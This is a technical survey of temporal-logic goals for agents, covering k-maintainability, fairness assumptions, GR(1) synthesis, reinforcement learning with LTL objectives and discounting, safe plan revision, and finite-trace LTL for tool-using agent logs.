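Baral and Eiter first presented the journal version's algorithm in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*. It avoids this mistake by ruling out any state from which the agent's own actions can't reach E within k steps, and any state from which an exogenous action could lead to a state already ruled out. Each exclusion may block another state's route to E, so the algorithm repeats both checks until nothing changes. In the example, it rules out g, then f, and finds that b still has a three-step route. If it rules out an initial state, no k-maintaining law exists. An action with several possible outcomes counts as part of a route only if every outcome leads to E in time.

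This takes time proportional to k times the size of the system's description, which is linear if k stays below a fixed limit. A variant that allows any finite k also takes linear time. Baral and colleagues prove that the problem is PTIME-complete when the description lists every state, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. It is EXPTIME-complete when variables describe the states. They also considered using a general algorithm for temporal goals and found that its running time would be exponential in k.

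### Database triggers and limited disturbances

The idea is easiest to justify when the designer can create the undisturbed period. Nakamura and colleagues' main example is a database with one table of employees and one of departments. The database is consistent when every employee's department exists and every department's manager is an employee of that department. Users can delete employees at any time, which is the exogenous action. If someone deletes a manager, a trigger (an update the database carries out automatically) restores consistency by the drastic step of deleting the department and all its remaining employees.

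If users could keep deleting managers while the trigger was running, the database might never become consistent, even if the trigger worked correctly. This doesn't happen in practice, because databases block outside updates until the triggers have finished.

The designer can also use k to work out how often the database can accept outside updates. If each transition takes at most t seconds, the database can accept one update every k·t seconds. With k = 2 and t = 0.005, that is 100 updates a second, provided they arrive at least a hundredth of a second apart. Conversely, a required update rate puts an upper limit on k. If updates are always at least k·t seconds apart, the database returns to a consistent state after each one, so it satisfies □◇E after all.

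Nakamura and colleagues also generalise maintainability to allow some disturbances during recovery. A set of states is (k, l)-supportable if, from every state in the closure, every trajectory with at most l exogenous actions in its next k steps reaches E within those k steps. When l = 0, this is k-maintainability.

In the five-state system, two steps by the agent are always enough, however many exogenous actions come between them. After a1 the system is at s2 or s3, and the agent's next action leads to s4 from either. The system is therefore (l + 2, l)-supportable for every l. With ten disturbances, for example, recovery takes at most twelve steps. But the system isn't (m, m)-supportable for any m, because all m steps could be e2. Stability, apart from a condition that rules out dead ends, amounts to (m, m)-supportability for some m.

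Baral and colleagues correct another claim in the 2000 paper, that every system that can be made stable is maintainable. Suppose a passenger on an island can only wait for a ferry, and the ferry's arrival is the only thing that can happen there. If the good state is being on the mainland, every trajectory reaches it, but the passenger can't reach it by her own actions. A system can thus depend on exogenous actions to reach a good state, as well as be disturbed by them.

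### When the quiet period never comes

Unlike the database, many agents can't enforce their own quiet periods. Baral and colleagues describe an agent with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. Outsiders put objects into the first buffer. In each step, the agent can move one object from one buffer to the other or remove one from the second buffer by processing it. Its goal is to keep the first buffer empty. If both are full, it has to process three objects and move three across, so the system is 6-maintainable.

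Suppose the first buffer contains one object and the second contains two. Someone inserts an object into the first buffer. The agent moves one object across, which fills the second buffer, and then processes one, so the buffers again contain one and two objects. If this repeats forever, the first buffer is never empty. One insertion every three steps is therefore enough to make a 6-maintaining agent fail, even though the agent takes the other two steps.

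The formula for k = 6 is true on this trajectory, but only because the agent never gets six steps in a row without a disturbance. If this workload is normal, calling the system maintainable is misleading. We have to compare k with how often disturbances happen.

Choosing the law with the smallest k can also be a mistake. Suppose the five-state system had a second route from s1 to s4 that took three steps and that no exogenous action could disturb. The shortest-path algorithm would still choose the route through s2, because it has the smaller k, even though every trajectory from s1 on the longer route would satisfy □◇E. Nakamura and colleagues say they would prefer a mobile robot to take a path without an adversary who keeps putting obstacles in front of it, but their definition of maintainability doesn't favor paths that avoid disturbances.

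### Assuming a fair environment

We could instead keep □◇E as the objective and add an assumption about the environment. With e2 as the proposition that the action is e2, the five-state system satisfies

□◇¬e2 → □◇E

on every trajectory.

Suppose a trajectory violates □◇E. It can never enter E, because the system stays in E once it gets there. It also can't visit s3, which leads to E at the next step, and it can be at s1 only at the start. So from some position on, it stays at s2. Only e2 keeps it there, so e2 happens at every later position, which contradicts □◇¬e2.

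The assumption needs the □. On the trajectory where e2 repeats forever, ◇¬e2 is true because the agent takes a1 at the start.

This is a fairness assumption: the environment doesn't hold up the agent forever. It is often reasonable when disturbances are random. If e2 has a 90% chance of happening each time the system is at s2, independently of the past, the probability that it repeats forever is 0, and the system spends ten steps at s2 on average. But an adversary who wants to keep the agent out of E has no reason to satisfy the assumption.

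Like □◇E itself, fairness sets no deadline. Maintainability at least guarantees that the agent needs only two steps once the disturbance stops.

We also have to choose the right assumption. On the buffer trajectory above, □◇¬x is true because the agent acts infinitely often, but the first buffer is never empty. There we need to assume that the agent gets six steps in a row infinitely often. In general, a k-maintaining law satisfies

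□◇(k undisturbed steps follow) → □◇E,

because each undisturbed period contains a visit to E. So maintainability supplies a fairness assumption that is always sufficient, though sometimes stronger than necessary. In the five-state system, it would require two steps in a row, whereas a single one at s2 is enough.

### Several assumptions and several objectives

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study specifications of the form

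(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ).

A specification in generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), requires all the objectives to recur if all the assumptions recur. The five-state specification is the simplest case, with one assumption, ¬e2, and one objective, E. A full specification also lists the permitted initial states and the permitted moves of the agent and its environment.

In one of their examples, the environment presses the buttons of a lift and the controller decides where the lift goes. Each button stays on until the lift reaches its floor, and the lift moves at most one floor at a time. The objective for floor j is □◇(button j is off or the lift is at floor j). Since an unanswered button stays on, this can hold only if the lift answers every call. Another objective requires the lift to return to the first floor when nobody needs it.

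The button serves as the pending-request bit, so the response property for each floor already has the form □◇q. If a system doesn't store its requests this way, the designer adds the bit. Bloem and colleagues do this for any formula about the past by running a small deterministic automaton alongside the system. For example, an automaton that counts up to six can track whether the last six steps were undisturbed, so the assumption the buffer system needs also fits the GR(1) form.

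As with any conditional, a controller may be able to satisfy a GR(1) specification by making its assumption false. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment must always keep a signal x on, and x must equal the controller's signal y infinitely often. The controller must always keep y equal to x, but must also turn y off infinitely often. It can't do both if x stays on. It can still satisfy the plain implication by always setting y to the opposite of x. This violates the controller's first requirement, but it also violates the assumption that x equals y infinitely often.

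Bloem and colleagues therefore prefer a strict version, in which the controller has to obey its rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. No controller can then meet the specification, so the designer learns that something is wrong. But the strict version still lets a controller use permitted moves to keep the environment from meeting an assumption, so it is safer to assume only things the agent can't influence, such as how often e2 happens.

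### Computing a policy

Synthesis means computing a policy that satisfies a specification whatever the environment does, or showing that none exists. Bloem and colleagues treat it as a game between the agent and the environment. For one assumption p and one objective q, the agent can win from the positions in

νZ. μY. νX. ((q ∧ Pre Z) ∨ Pre Y ∨ (¬p ∧ Pre X)).

Pre Z is the set of positions from which the agent can ensure that the next position is in Z. μ denotes the set obtained by starting with no positions and adding more until nothing changes, and ν denotes the set obtained by starting with all positions and removing some until nothing changes.

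Each of the three parts in the formula describes one way to make progress:

- q ∧ Pre Z: the objective holds now, and the agent can carry on from a winning position.
- Pre Y: the agent can get closer to the objective. Since μ adds positions in rounds, each such step leads to an earlier round, so this can't go on forever.
- ¬p ∧ Pre X: the assumption fails now, and at the next step it either fails again or the agent makes progress. Since X uses ν, this may go on forever. But then the assumption doesn't recur, and the agent wins anyway.

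To apply this to the five-state system, we let each position of the game be a state together with the action that happens there. The computation of Y adds positions in this order:

| Round | Positions added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s4, a4), (s5, a5) | E holds |
| 2 | (s2, a2), (s3, a3) | the next state is s4 |
| 3 | (s2, e1), (s2, e2) | e1 leads to s3; after e2, either e2 happens again or the system moves closer to E |
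| 4 | (s1, a1) | every possible next position is in an earlier round |

All the positions are winning. Without the third part of the formula, (s2, e2) would never join Y, because another e2 could always follow. Then (s1, a1) wouldn't join either, which matches the earlier finding that the system is unstable from s1 and s2.

For several objectives, the computation uses one copy of Z for each and links the copies in a circle. The resulting policy works towards q₁, then q₂ and so on, and returns to q₁ after qₙ, so it needs a counter to track its current objective. For several assumptions, the innermost part has one version per assumption, because the agent wins if any one assumption stops recurring.

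With N states, the computation takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, each computing Pre for a whole set of positions at once. Synthesis for full LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The standard method translates the formula into an automaton and then makes that automaton deterministic, and each step can increase the size exponentially. GR(1) avoids both steps by having the designer supply deterministic automata from the start. But N can still be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

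GR(1) can't express some LTL properties, such as a list of separate conditions like "if p₁ recurs then q₁ recurs, and if p₂ recurs then q₂ recurs". Bloem and colleagues argue that many hardware specifications don't need such properties, and they synthesised an arbiter that decides which device may use a bus in a chip. Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, in *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, extend the approach to programs that work with integers or real numbers and hence have infinitely many states.

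### Synthesis in 2026

In GR(1), an assumption is a formula about what happens. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an assumption as a set of strategies that another agent might follow. In the paper's scenario, a manager gives tasks to several autonomous agents, can't look inside them, and knows only roughly what each will try to do. An agent may also have assumptions about the other agents' assumptions, and two agents may hold contradictory views of a third.

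They prove that these assumptions can be turned back into statements about trajectories. A strategy achieves a goal under an assumption exactly when it achieves "if the trajectory is one that the assumed strategies allow, then the goal holds" without any assumption. For example, suppose the source of e1 and e2 is a second agent whose strategy guarantees □◇¬e2. The first agent's task is then □◇¬e2 → □◇E, as before. The problem also remains 2EXPTIME-complete when assumptions are nested.

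An assumption that no strategy can meet makes the result worthless. Suppose we assume that the second agent guarantees infinitely many visits to s1. The system never returns to s1, so no strategy of the second agent meets this assumption, and every strategy of the first agent counts as a success.

Aminof and colleagues also show how to monitor a running system and determine which agent has made a move that violates its specification. This would help decide whether the agent or the environment is at fault for a failure. It wouldn't help with a pure fairness assumption, though, because no single occurrence of e2 violates □◇¬e2.

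So far the agent has been able to see what state it is in. Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, study controllers that can't see some of their inputs. Their specifications are for tasks that end, and the controller decides when to stop. In one example, the controller sees an input i, sets an output o, and doesn't see another input u. If u is on at the last step, o must have equalled i at some step. If u is off at the last step, i or o must have been on at some step. A controller that sees u can always finish in one step. Without seeing u, it has to satisfy both conditions, so it needs a second step if i is off at the first. It can then set o off at the first step and on at the second.

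The usual method first builds a complete automaton, in which each state represents a set of possibilities the controller can't rule out, and then searches it for a winning policy. Alon and colleagues build the automaton during the search, so they construct only the parts needed. Their program greatly outperformed earlier tools in their tests, although the worst-case complexity is still 2EXPTIME.

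### Maintenance goals in agent programs

Agent programming languages such as 2APL and Jadex, which let programmers write an agent's beliefs, goals and plans directly, often distinguish between two kinds of maintenance goal. An agent with a proactive goal tries to foresee and prevent violations of a condition φ, while an agent with a reactive goal restores φ after a violation. In LTL, we can write the proactive goal as □φ and the reactive one as □(¬φ → ◇φ), which is equivalent to □◇φ. A k-maintaining control law guarantees that the agent achieves the reactive goal if there are infinitely often k consecutive steps without interference from the environment. Maintainability alone doesn't guarantee this.

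*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) adds more specific types of goal. Most of its examples involve an office assistant that books meetings and travel.

| Goal | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep φ true | □φ | |
| Keep φ true until τ | φ U τ | Book no travel until the budget is approved. |
| Keep φ true from some occurrence of τ on | ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | |
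| Keep φ true from some occurrence of τ until τ′ | ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | Schedule a meeting, then keep the participants available until it takes place. |
| Do this after every τ | □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | Whenever the money runs out, book no travel until there is a new budget. |

The travel rule already depends on the environment. Dastani and colleagues mention that the approval may be entirely outside the agent's control. Because U is the strong until, an assistant that correctly books nothing violates φ U τ if approval never comes. The rule needs either the weak until or an assumption that someone will approve the budget.

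To make these goals executable, Dastani and colleagues translate them into two basic goals that existing languages support, achieving φ and maintaining φ until τ. An agent with the goal □φ starts to maintain φ if it believes φ is true, but achieves φ first if it believes φ is false. This is sensible, but in that second case the resulting behaviour satisfies ◇□φ, not □φ, which was already false at the start.

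The translation assumes that an agent with an achieve goal eventually believes it has achieved that goal, and that a condition the agent is maintaining never becomes false in its beliefs. Dastani and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic, the second because some agents look ahead and avoid actions that would violate the condition.

In a disturbed system, either assumption can fail. An agent at s1 with the goal of achieving E never succeeds if e2 repeats forever. The assumption that it will succeed is justified only if the agent gets two undisturbed steps or the environment is fair. Once the system is in E, the agent can maintain E, because no exogenous action is possible there. But if we add an exogenous action that takes the system from s5 back to s1, looking ahead doesn't help, because every control action at s4 leads to s5 and the agent can't prevent the exogenous action there.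 A reactive goal still works, because the agent can return to E after each disturbance. The system therefore remains 2-maintainable, and □◇¬e2 → □◇E remains true.

The meeting goal has the same weakness. Dastani and colleagues want the assistant to negotiate a new time if an important participant drops out, but the basic maintain goal rests on the assumption that nobody ever does. When someone falls ill, the assistant needs a reactive goal, and the participants' plans must stay fixed long enough for them to agree on another date.

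## An agent that learns: temporal goals, rewards and changed plans

The policies in the previous section came from a complete description of the system. A learning agent has no such description and has to find out by trial and error what its actions do. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which gives the agent a number at every step, and the agent looks for a policy with a high expected total. Later rewards usually count for less, which keeps the total finite on an endless trajectory. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and a discount γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes the expected value of

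r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A designer who wants □◇E has to turn it into rewards. The obvious choice is to pay 1 for every visit to E.

### Paying for each visit

Suppose policy A visits E only at positions 0 to 9, while policy B visits E at positions 99, 199, 299 and so on. Then B satisfies □◇E and A does not.

| Discount γ | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.51 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 9.56 | 0.58 |
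| 0.999 | 9.96 | 9.51 |
| 0.9999 | 10.00 | 99.5 |

At a discount of 0.9, the agent values A about 200,000 times as much as B. B overtakes A only when the discount reaches about 0.99904.

To choose a discount that high, the designer has to know how long the agent needs between visits and how many visits a bad policy can collect before it stops making them. If B's visits were 10,000 steps apart instead of 100, the discount would have to be above about 0.99999. The same is true if B's visits are 100 steps apart but A collects a thousand early ones. For any fixed discount below 1, there is an environment where B's visits are so far apart that ten early visits are worth more than all of them. A learner that doesn't yet know its environment can't tell whether it is in such an environment.

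If the environment is finite and deterministic, and policies depend only on the current state, a high enough discount factor γ always ranks the policies that satisfy □◇E above those that don't. As γ approaches 1, the value of a policy that satisfies □◇E grows without limit, while the value of any other policy can't exceed its finite number of visits to E.

Discounted rewards for visiting E can favour the wrong action when outcomes are random. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe a choice between two actions. The safe action leads to a loop that visits E at every second step. The risky one leads with probability α to a state in E where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. The safe action satisfies □◇E with probability 1 and the risky one with probability α. With a reward of 1 per visit and discount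 factor γ, their values are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ). If α and γ are both 0.9, the safe action has value 5.3 and the risky one 9.

Raising the discount doesn't help, because visits in the risky loop are twice as frequent. Lowering it can. By Voloshin and colleagues' formula, the agent chooses the safe action if γ is below (1 − α)/α, which is 1/9 in this example, so their claim that no discount avoids the mistake when α is above 1/2 isn't quite right. But with a discount that low, the agent would choose A over B, so no single discount makes an agent that might face either choice decide correctly in both.

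### What rewards and formulas can express

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives by asking which rankings of policies each can produce in every finite environment. They find that discounted rewards can't produce some of the rankings that LTL can, and vice versa. A different reward might still do better than 1 per visit.

One of their examples can be read as a robot that starts at home and at each step leaves for good with probability α. It satisfies □◇h with probability 1 if α is 0, but with probability 0 if α is even slightly above 0, because it will eventually leave. Under this formula, never leaving is therefore better than every other policy, and all the others are equally bad.

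No discounted reward can do this. A tiny α makes the robot very unlikely to leave soon, and what happens much later hardly affects the total, so a small change in α changes the value only slightly. With a reward of 1 for each step that begins at home and γ = 0.9, the values are 10 for α = 0, 9.91 for α = 0.001 and 1 for α = 1. The result also holds for reward machines, which are reward functions with a finite memory.

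The formula's ranking may not be the better one, though. A robot that stays home for a thousand steps on average seems preferable to one that leaves immediately, and a learner needs such differences to improve gradually. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training often fails to reach the best policy, but a designer who can find that policy only needs the reward and the formula to agree on it, as they do here.

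Conversely, rewards can rank policies in ways that an LTL formula can't. An environment with one state and three actions has three policies that each repeat a single action. Giving the actions rewards of 1, 0 and −1 ranks these policies first, second and third. An LTL formula is either true or false on the one trajectory each policy produces, so at least two of the policies must tie.

Another of their examples gives a goal that LTL can express and plain rewards cannot, without relying on rare events. A robot alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. We want it to press different colours in the two rooms, which we can write as □(red → ○blue) ∧ □(blue → ○red). A plain reward depends only on the room and the button. For red-then-blue to score higher than red-then-red, blue must earn a higher reward than red in the second room. But for blue-then-red to score higher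 than blue-then-blue, red must earn the higher reward there. A reward machine solves this problem because its state records the previous button.

### What finite experience can guarantee

A designer could also give the learner the formula itself and ask for a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying it. Yang and colleagues prove that for most formulas no algorithm can offer a useful guarantee.

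Their criterion is a version of "probably approximately correct" learning. The algorithm receives a tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ, samples N transitions from the environment, and outputs a policy. A formula is learnable if some algorithm ensures, in every finite environment, that

P(the policy's probability of satisfying φ is within ε of the best possible) ≥ 1 − δ,

where N is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The policy may use the whole history. The impossibility result holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state without having to get there first.

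Only finitary formulas pass, meaning those for which a fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether they are true. Three classic control tasks fail when written in LTL: keeping a pole upright (□up), driving a car to the top of a hill (◇goal), and swinging up a pendulum and keeping it up (◇□up).

The proof uses pairs of environments that look the same until something rare happens. Suppose a server has one request waiting and two buttons. One button sends the answer with probability p, and the other permanently breaks the server with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens and the server can try again. The second environment swaps the buttons. Pressing the button that sends the answer until it works satisfies □(request → ◇answer) with probability 1, while always pressing the other button satisfies it with probability 0.

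The chance that N presses have no effect is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the learner can only guess. Yang and colleagues derive from this that a learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. As p approaches 0, the required number of presses grows without limit while the numbers of states and actions stay the same, so no polynomial in the numbers of states and actions can bound it.

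The result for □◇E follows if E contains only the state the server stays in after answering. More generally, Yang and colleagues look for a pattern that violates the formula if it repeats forever, but can still be continued into a satisfying trajectory after any finite number of repetitions, or the reverse. They prove that every non-finitary formula has such a pattern, and they make the waiting state produce it.

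The first H positions therefore cannot settle any formula □◇φ unless it is trivial, meaning true on every trajectory or on none. The formula is prefix-independent, so replacing those positions with any others leaves its truth unchanged. If they also settled its truth, it would have the same truth value on every trajectory. The first H positions also cannot settle a response property when its trigger can occur without an immediate response, as in the example.

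Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they make rare events in the distant future unimportant. If p is one in a million, γ is 0.9 and an answer earns a reward of 1, even the best policy has a value below 0.00001, so pressing the wrong button is nearly optimal. A guarantee that the learner will find a near-optimal policy therefore no longer ensures that requests receive answers.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms that learn from LTL formulas, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples in the button environment. Each algorithm eventually found good policies, but as p fell it needed more and more samples to have a 90% chance of doing so, which means someone who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop training.

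### Knowing something about the environment

The theorem covers algorithms that must work in every environment, so an assumption about the environment can restore the guarantee. For □◇E, it is enough to assume that the environment is irreducible, which rules out traps such as the broken server. Even the random agent from the earlier section is then optimal.

Another useful assumption is a lower limit on the probabilities of possible transitions. If the learner knows that p is at least 0.01, 230 presses are enough to find the right button with probability 95%. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives this kind of guarantee for general environments, and one by Fu and Topcu whose guarantee depends on knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

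Ashok and colleagues give a weaker assurance for guarantee properties such as ◇g. Their algorithm runs for a fixed time and then reports how far from optimal its policy could be. The reported gap can be 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

### Tracking the formula with an automaton

Many methods first combine the environment with a Büchi automaton for the formula, so that the agent observes the states of both. For a response property, the automaton's state is the pending bit, which records whether a request is still waiting for a response. The designer can then reward visits to accepting states. In any environment, a trajectory that visits accepting states infinitely often satisfies the formula, provided the agent correctly observes which propositions are true.

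Voloshin and colleagues use a kind of automaton in which the agent makes some of the choices, which allows it to also handle formulas outside the recurrence class. For ◇□y, which they call "stability" and this report calls persistence, the automaton starts in a waiting state. The agent can jump to the accepting state at any time, but if y is ever false after the jump, the automaton moves to a dead end. The agent therefore has to learn when it can keep y true from then on.

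The automaton doesn't solve the discounting problem, because the agent may still prefer ten early accepting visits to an endless series of later ones.

### Discounting only at accepting visits

Voloshin and colleagues propose "eventual discounting", which applies the discount only when the automaton is in an accepting state. The first visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1, the second γ, the third γ² and so on, however many steps pass between them. A trajectory with k visits has a total reward of (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), and one with infinitely many has a total of 1/(1 − γ).

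At γ = 0.9, policy A is still worth 6.51, but B is now worth 10. B is worth more than A for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The safe action is also worth more than the risky one, at 1/(1 − γ) compared with α/(1 − γ).

The agent can still choose the wrong policy, because trajectories that violate the formula can collect some reward. Suppose one policy satisfies □◇E with probability 0.5 and otherwise never visits E. Another satisfies it with probability 0.45 and otherwise visits E a hundred times before stopping. At γ = 0.99, the first policy is worth 50 and the second about 80, so the agent chooses the second, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula. It chooses the first only if γ is above about 0.99905.

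Voloshin and colleagues bound this kind of error. If a policy is optimal under eventual discounting, its probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most

2m · log(1/γ),

where m is the highest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on trajectories that violate the formula. In the example, m is 100. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 2, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 1, but at γ = 0.9999 it is 0.02.

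If there are finitely many states and actions, it is enough to consider deterministic policies, for which m is finite. So some discount is high enough, but choosing it again requires some knowledge of the environment. For instance, a machine that works in E and has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking for good at each step makes about a million visits before it fails. With infinitely many policies, m can be infinite, and then the bound gives no information.

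The bound also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for these rewards. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the result of Yang and colleagues still applies, so no finite amount of experience can ensure this in every environment.

Because the agent may go a long time without any reward, Voloshin and colleagues reuse each real step for every state of the automaton. For example, when a server sends an answer while nothing is pending, the agent also records what would have happened if a request had been pending. This needs no extra interaction with the environment, because the automaton's rules are known and its state doesn't affect the environment.

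Voloshin and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds, a continuous two-dimensional world and a driving simulator. In one grid world, a ghost chased the agent with probability 0.8 and moved randomly otherwise. Reusing experience clearly sped up learning in every environment except the driving simulator. The trained agents appeared to carry out their tasks, but the researchers note that nobody can yet calculate a policy's probability of satisfying the formula in the continuous environments. The results therefore show that the agents do well for a while, which is weaker than satisfying □◇.

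### Average rewards

We could also stop discounting and maximize the average reward per step over the whole trajectory. With a reward of 1 per visit, policy A gets 0 and B gets 0.01, so the agent prefers B and we don't have to choose a discount factor.

But the average measures how often the agent visits E, not whether it keeps returning. The safe action has an average of 0.5 and the risky action has an average of α, so the agent still chooses the risky action whenever α is above 0.5. The robot that comes home only at time steps that are powers of two satisfies □◇h, but its average is 0.

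A counter can fix this if we know how many steps a good policy takes between visits to E. Suppose we give a reward of 1 at each step if E has held at least once in the last L steps. A trajectory that stops visiting E has an average reward of 0, and no trajectory has an average above 1, so a policy's expected average can't exceed its probability of satisfying □◇E. If some policy has the highest possible probability and, whenever it succeeds, its visits are eventually never more than L steps apart, then its expected average equals that probability. Any policy that maximizes the expected average must then also have the highest probability of satisfying □◇E. With L = 2, for instance, the safe action has an expected average of 1 and the risky one has an expected average of α.

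An average reward also doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the trajectory. Subramani and colleagues give an environment with two routes to the same final loop, where an average reward can't express a preference for one route but the formula ◇(the robot takes the upper route) can. Ignoring the beginning is harmless for □◇φ, which is prefix-independent, but not for response properties. A single unanswered request doesn't change the average unless the rewards depend on the pending bit. If the reward is 1 at each step when no request is pending and 0 otherwise, a server that never answers its only request averages 0, and a server that never receives a request averages 1.

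Yang and colleagues point out that learning algorithms for average rewards also have no general performance guarantee without assumptions about the environment.

### Changing the meaning of the goal

The remaining option is to replace □◇E with a more limited goal, such as "E holds at least once in each of the first 100 blocks of 100 steps". Policy B satisfies this, and A violates it in the second block. The first 10,000 steps always determine whether the formula holds, so it is finitary and therefore learnable in every finite environment.

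To prove that finitary formulas are learnable, Yang and colleagues add a record of the formula's progress to the state and pay a reward if the agent succeeds by the deadline. Known algorithms can learn to maximize such rewards from a polynomial number of samples. The polynomial may depend on the formula, though, so a formula with a long deadline can require many samples. The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent does after the deadline.

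Other researchers keep the temporal operators but give them a less demanding meaning, or use a parameter, such as a discount, so that the objective approaches ordinary LTL as the parameter nears its limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the parameterized objectives are learnable for any fixed parameter value. If so, the learner would have a guarantee for the approximate objective, but how closely that objective matches the LTL formula would still depend on the environment.

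### Changing a plan that already works

So far the agent has started without a good policy. Gordon considers an agent that starts with a plan verified by a model checker and later changes it to adapt to new circumstances. Verifying the new plan from scratch after every change can be slow, because the model checker has to search the joint states of all the agents, and ten agents with ten states each can have ten billion joint states. Gordon therefore asks which changes are safe to make without verifying the plan again.

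Each plan is a finite automaton. Its edges are labeled with the actions, possibly of several agents at once, that move it from one state to another. Learning adds, removes or moves edges or the actions on them. In the results below, "may fail" means that some changes of the given kind break the property.

| Change to a single plan | Invariance, □¬p | Response, □(p → ◇q) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an edge or some of its actions | preserved | preserved |
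| Move an action to another existing edge from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | preserved | may fail |
| Move an action to a new edge that leads to a different state | may fail | may fail |
| Add an edge, or add actions to an existing one | may fail | may fail |

Removing part of a plan is safe because it only removes trajectories. If every trajectory of the old plan satisfied an LTL property, such as □◇E, so does every trajectory that remains. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without another check. But the plan may no longer be useful. Deleting every action that triggers a response makes the response property vacuously true, and deleting too much leaves no trajectories at all. Gordon says that the learner has to check separately that some trajectories remain.

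Redirecting an action can break a response property while preserving every invariance property. In Gordon's counterexample, the response property is □(a → ◇d). In state 2 of the plan, the agent can take action e and stay there, or take a and move to state 3, after which d eventually follows. If learning redirects a so that, like e, it leads back to state 2, the agent can take a forever without ever reaching d, which violates the property. Every invariance property still holds because no new action has become possible.

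Stability is vulnerable for the same reason, because a new loop at a reachable state outside E is a cycle that avoids E.

Some of these results don't carry over directly when several agents have separate plans. Adding an action to an existing edge in one agent's plan can create a new joint transition. The added action may then act like a new edge in the combined plan and lead to joint states the model checker has never examined.

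### Checking only what changed

For changes that aren't always safe, Gordon gives faster ways to recheck. One updates only the joint states that contain the changed part of a plan, instead of rebuilding them all. Another starts the search from those states and follows only the changed action and what can happen after it.

The simplest tests apply when a single plan gains a new action on an existing edge. For the invariance property □¬p, we need only check that the new action isn't forbidden. For a response property, the new action must not be a trigger, and if all the old actions on the edge were responses, it must be a response too, because that edge may have supplied the response to an earlier trigger. The invariance test is exact, while the response test never accepts a harmful change but sometimes rejects a harmless one.

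Gordon measured speedups of up to half a billion times over standard verification for one of the incremental methods, though typical speedups were smaller.

The general search cannot check the full response property because it uses a deterministic Büchi automaton to recognise violations. A violation here means that some request stays pending forever, which is a persistence property that no such automaton can recognise. Gordon therefore checks only that the first trigger gets a response, which is sometimes equivalent to checking every trigger and was in all of the experiments. The simple test for a new action on an edge does cover the full response property.

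### When the plan keeps changing

An agent that changes plans while running can violate a response property even if each of its plans satisfies it. Suppose a server can answer a request from state r in two steps, through either u or v. Plan X goes through u, and returns to r if it finds itself at v. Plan Y goes through v, and returns to r if it finds itself at u. Either plan answers every request if the server sticks to it. But if the server starts with X and switches to Y whenever it reaches u and to X whenever it reaches v, it repeats the states r, u, r, v forever and never answers.

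Invariance doesn't have this problem, because each step follows a plan that never takes the forbidden action. Stability still holds after any finite number of plan changes if the last plan satisfies □◇E from the state in which it takes over, because □◇E is prefix-independent.

Even one change of plan can violate a response property. If the model checker covers only requests that arrive under the new plan, a request still pending from the old plan may never get an answer. A simple remedy is to change plans only when no request is pending, and only to a plan that satisfies the response property from the current state. Each request then arrives under a verified plan that stays in force until the server answers it.

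## Tool-using agents judged on finite records

Every trajectory so far has been infinite, but a language model that answers a question by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file reader, makes perhaps a few dozen calls and then stops. The log of those calls is the only evidence of whether it followed the rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example that every search must eventually lead to a citation, which is the response property □(s → ◇c), with s for "the agent searches" and c for "the agent cites". On a log, "eventually" can only mean "before the log ends", and this changes what □ and ◇ can express.

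### Truth clauses for a log that ends

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gives LTL a meaning on finite sequences. If "last" is the final position, the clauses for atomic propositions, ¬ and ∧ stay the same, and the others become:

- τ[i] ⊨ ○φ when i < last and τ[i+1] ⊨ φ.
- τ[i] ⊨ φ U ψ when there is some k with i ≤ k ≤ last such that τ[k] ⊨ ψ, and τ[j] ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k.

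At position i, ◇φ requires φ to hold at some position from i to the end, and □φ requires it to hold at all of them. At the last position, every formula ○φ is false, including ○true, because there is no next position.

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), also define a weak next, ●φ, which is true at the last position whatever φ is:

- τ[i] ⊨ ●φ when i = last or τ[i+1] ⊨ φ.

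The unfolding laws need both the strong next ○ and the weak next ●, and become ◇φ = φ ∨ ○◇φ and □φ = φ ∧ ●□φ. If the second law used ○, □φ would be false at the last position and therefore at every earlier one.

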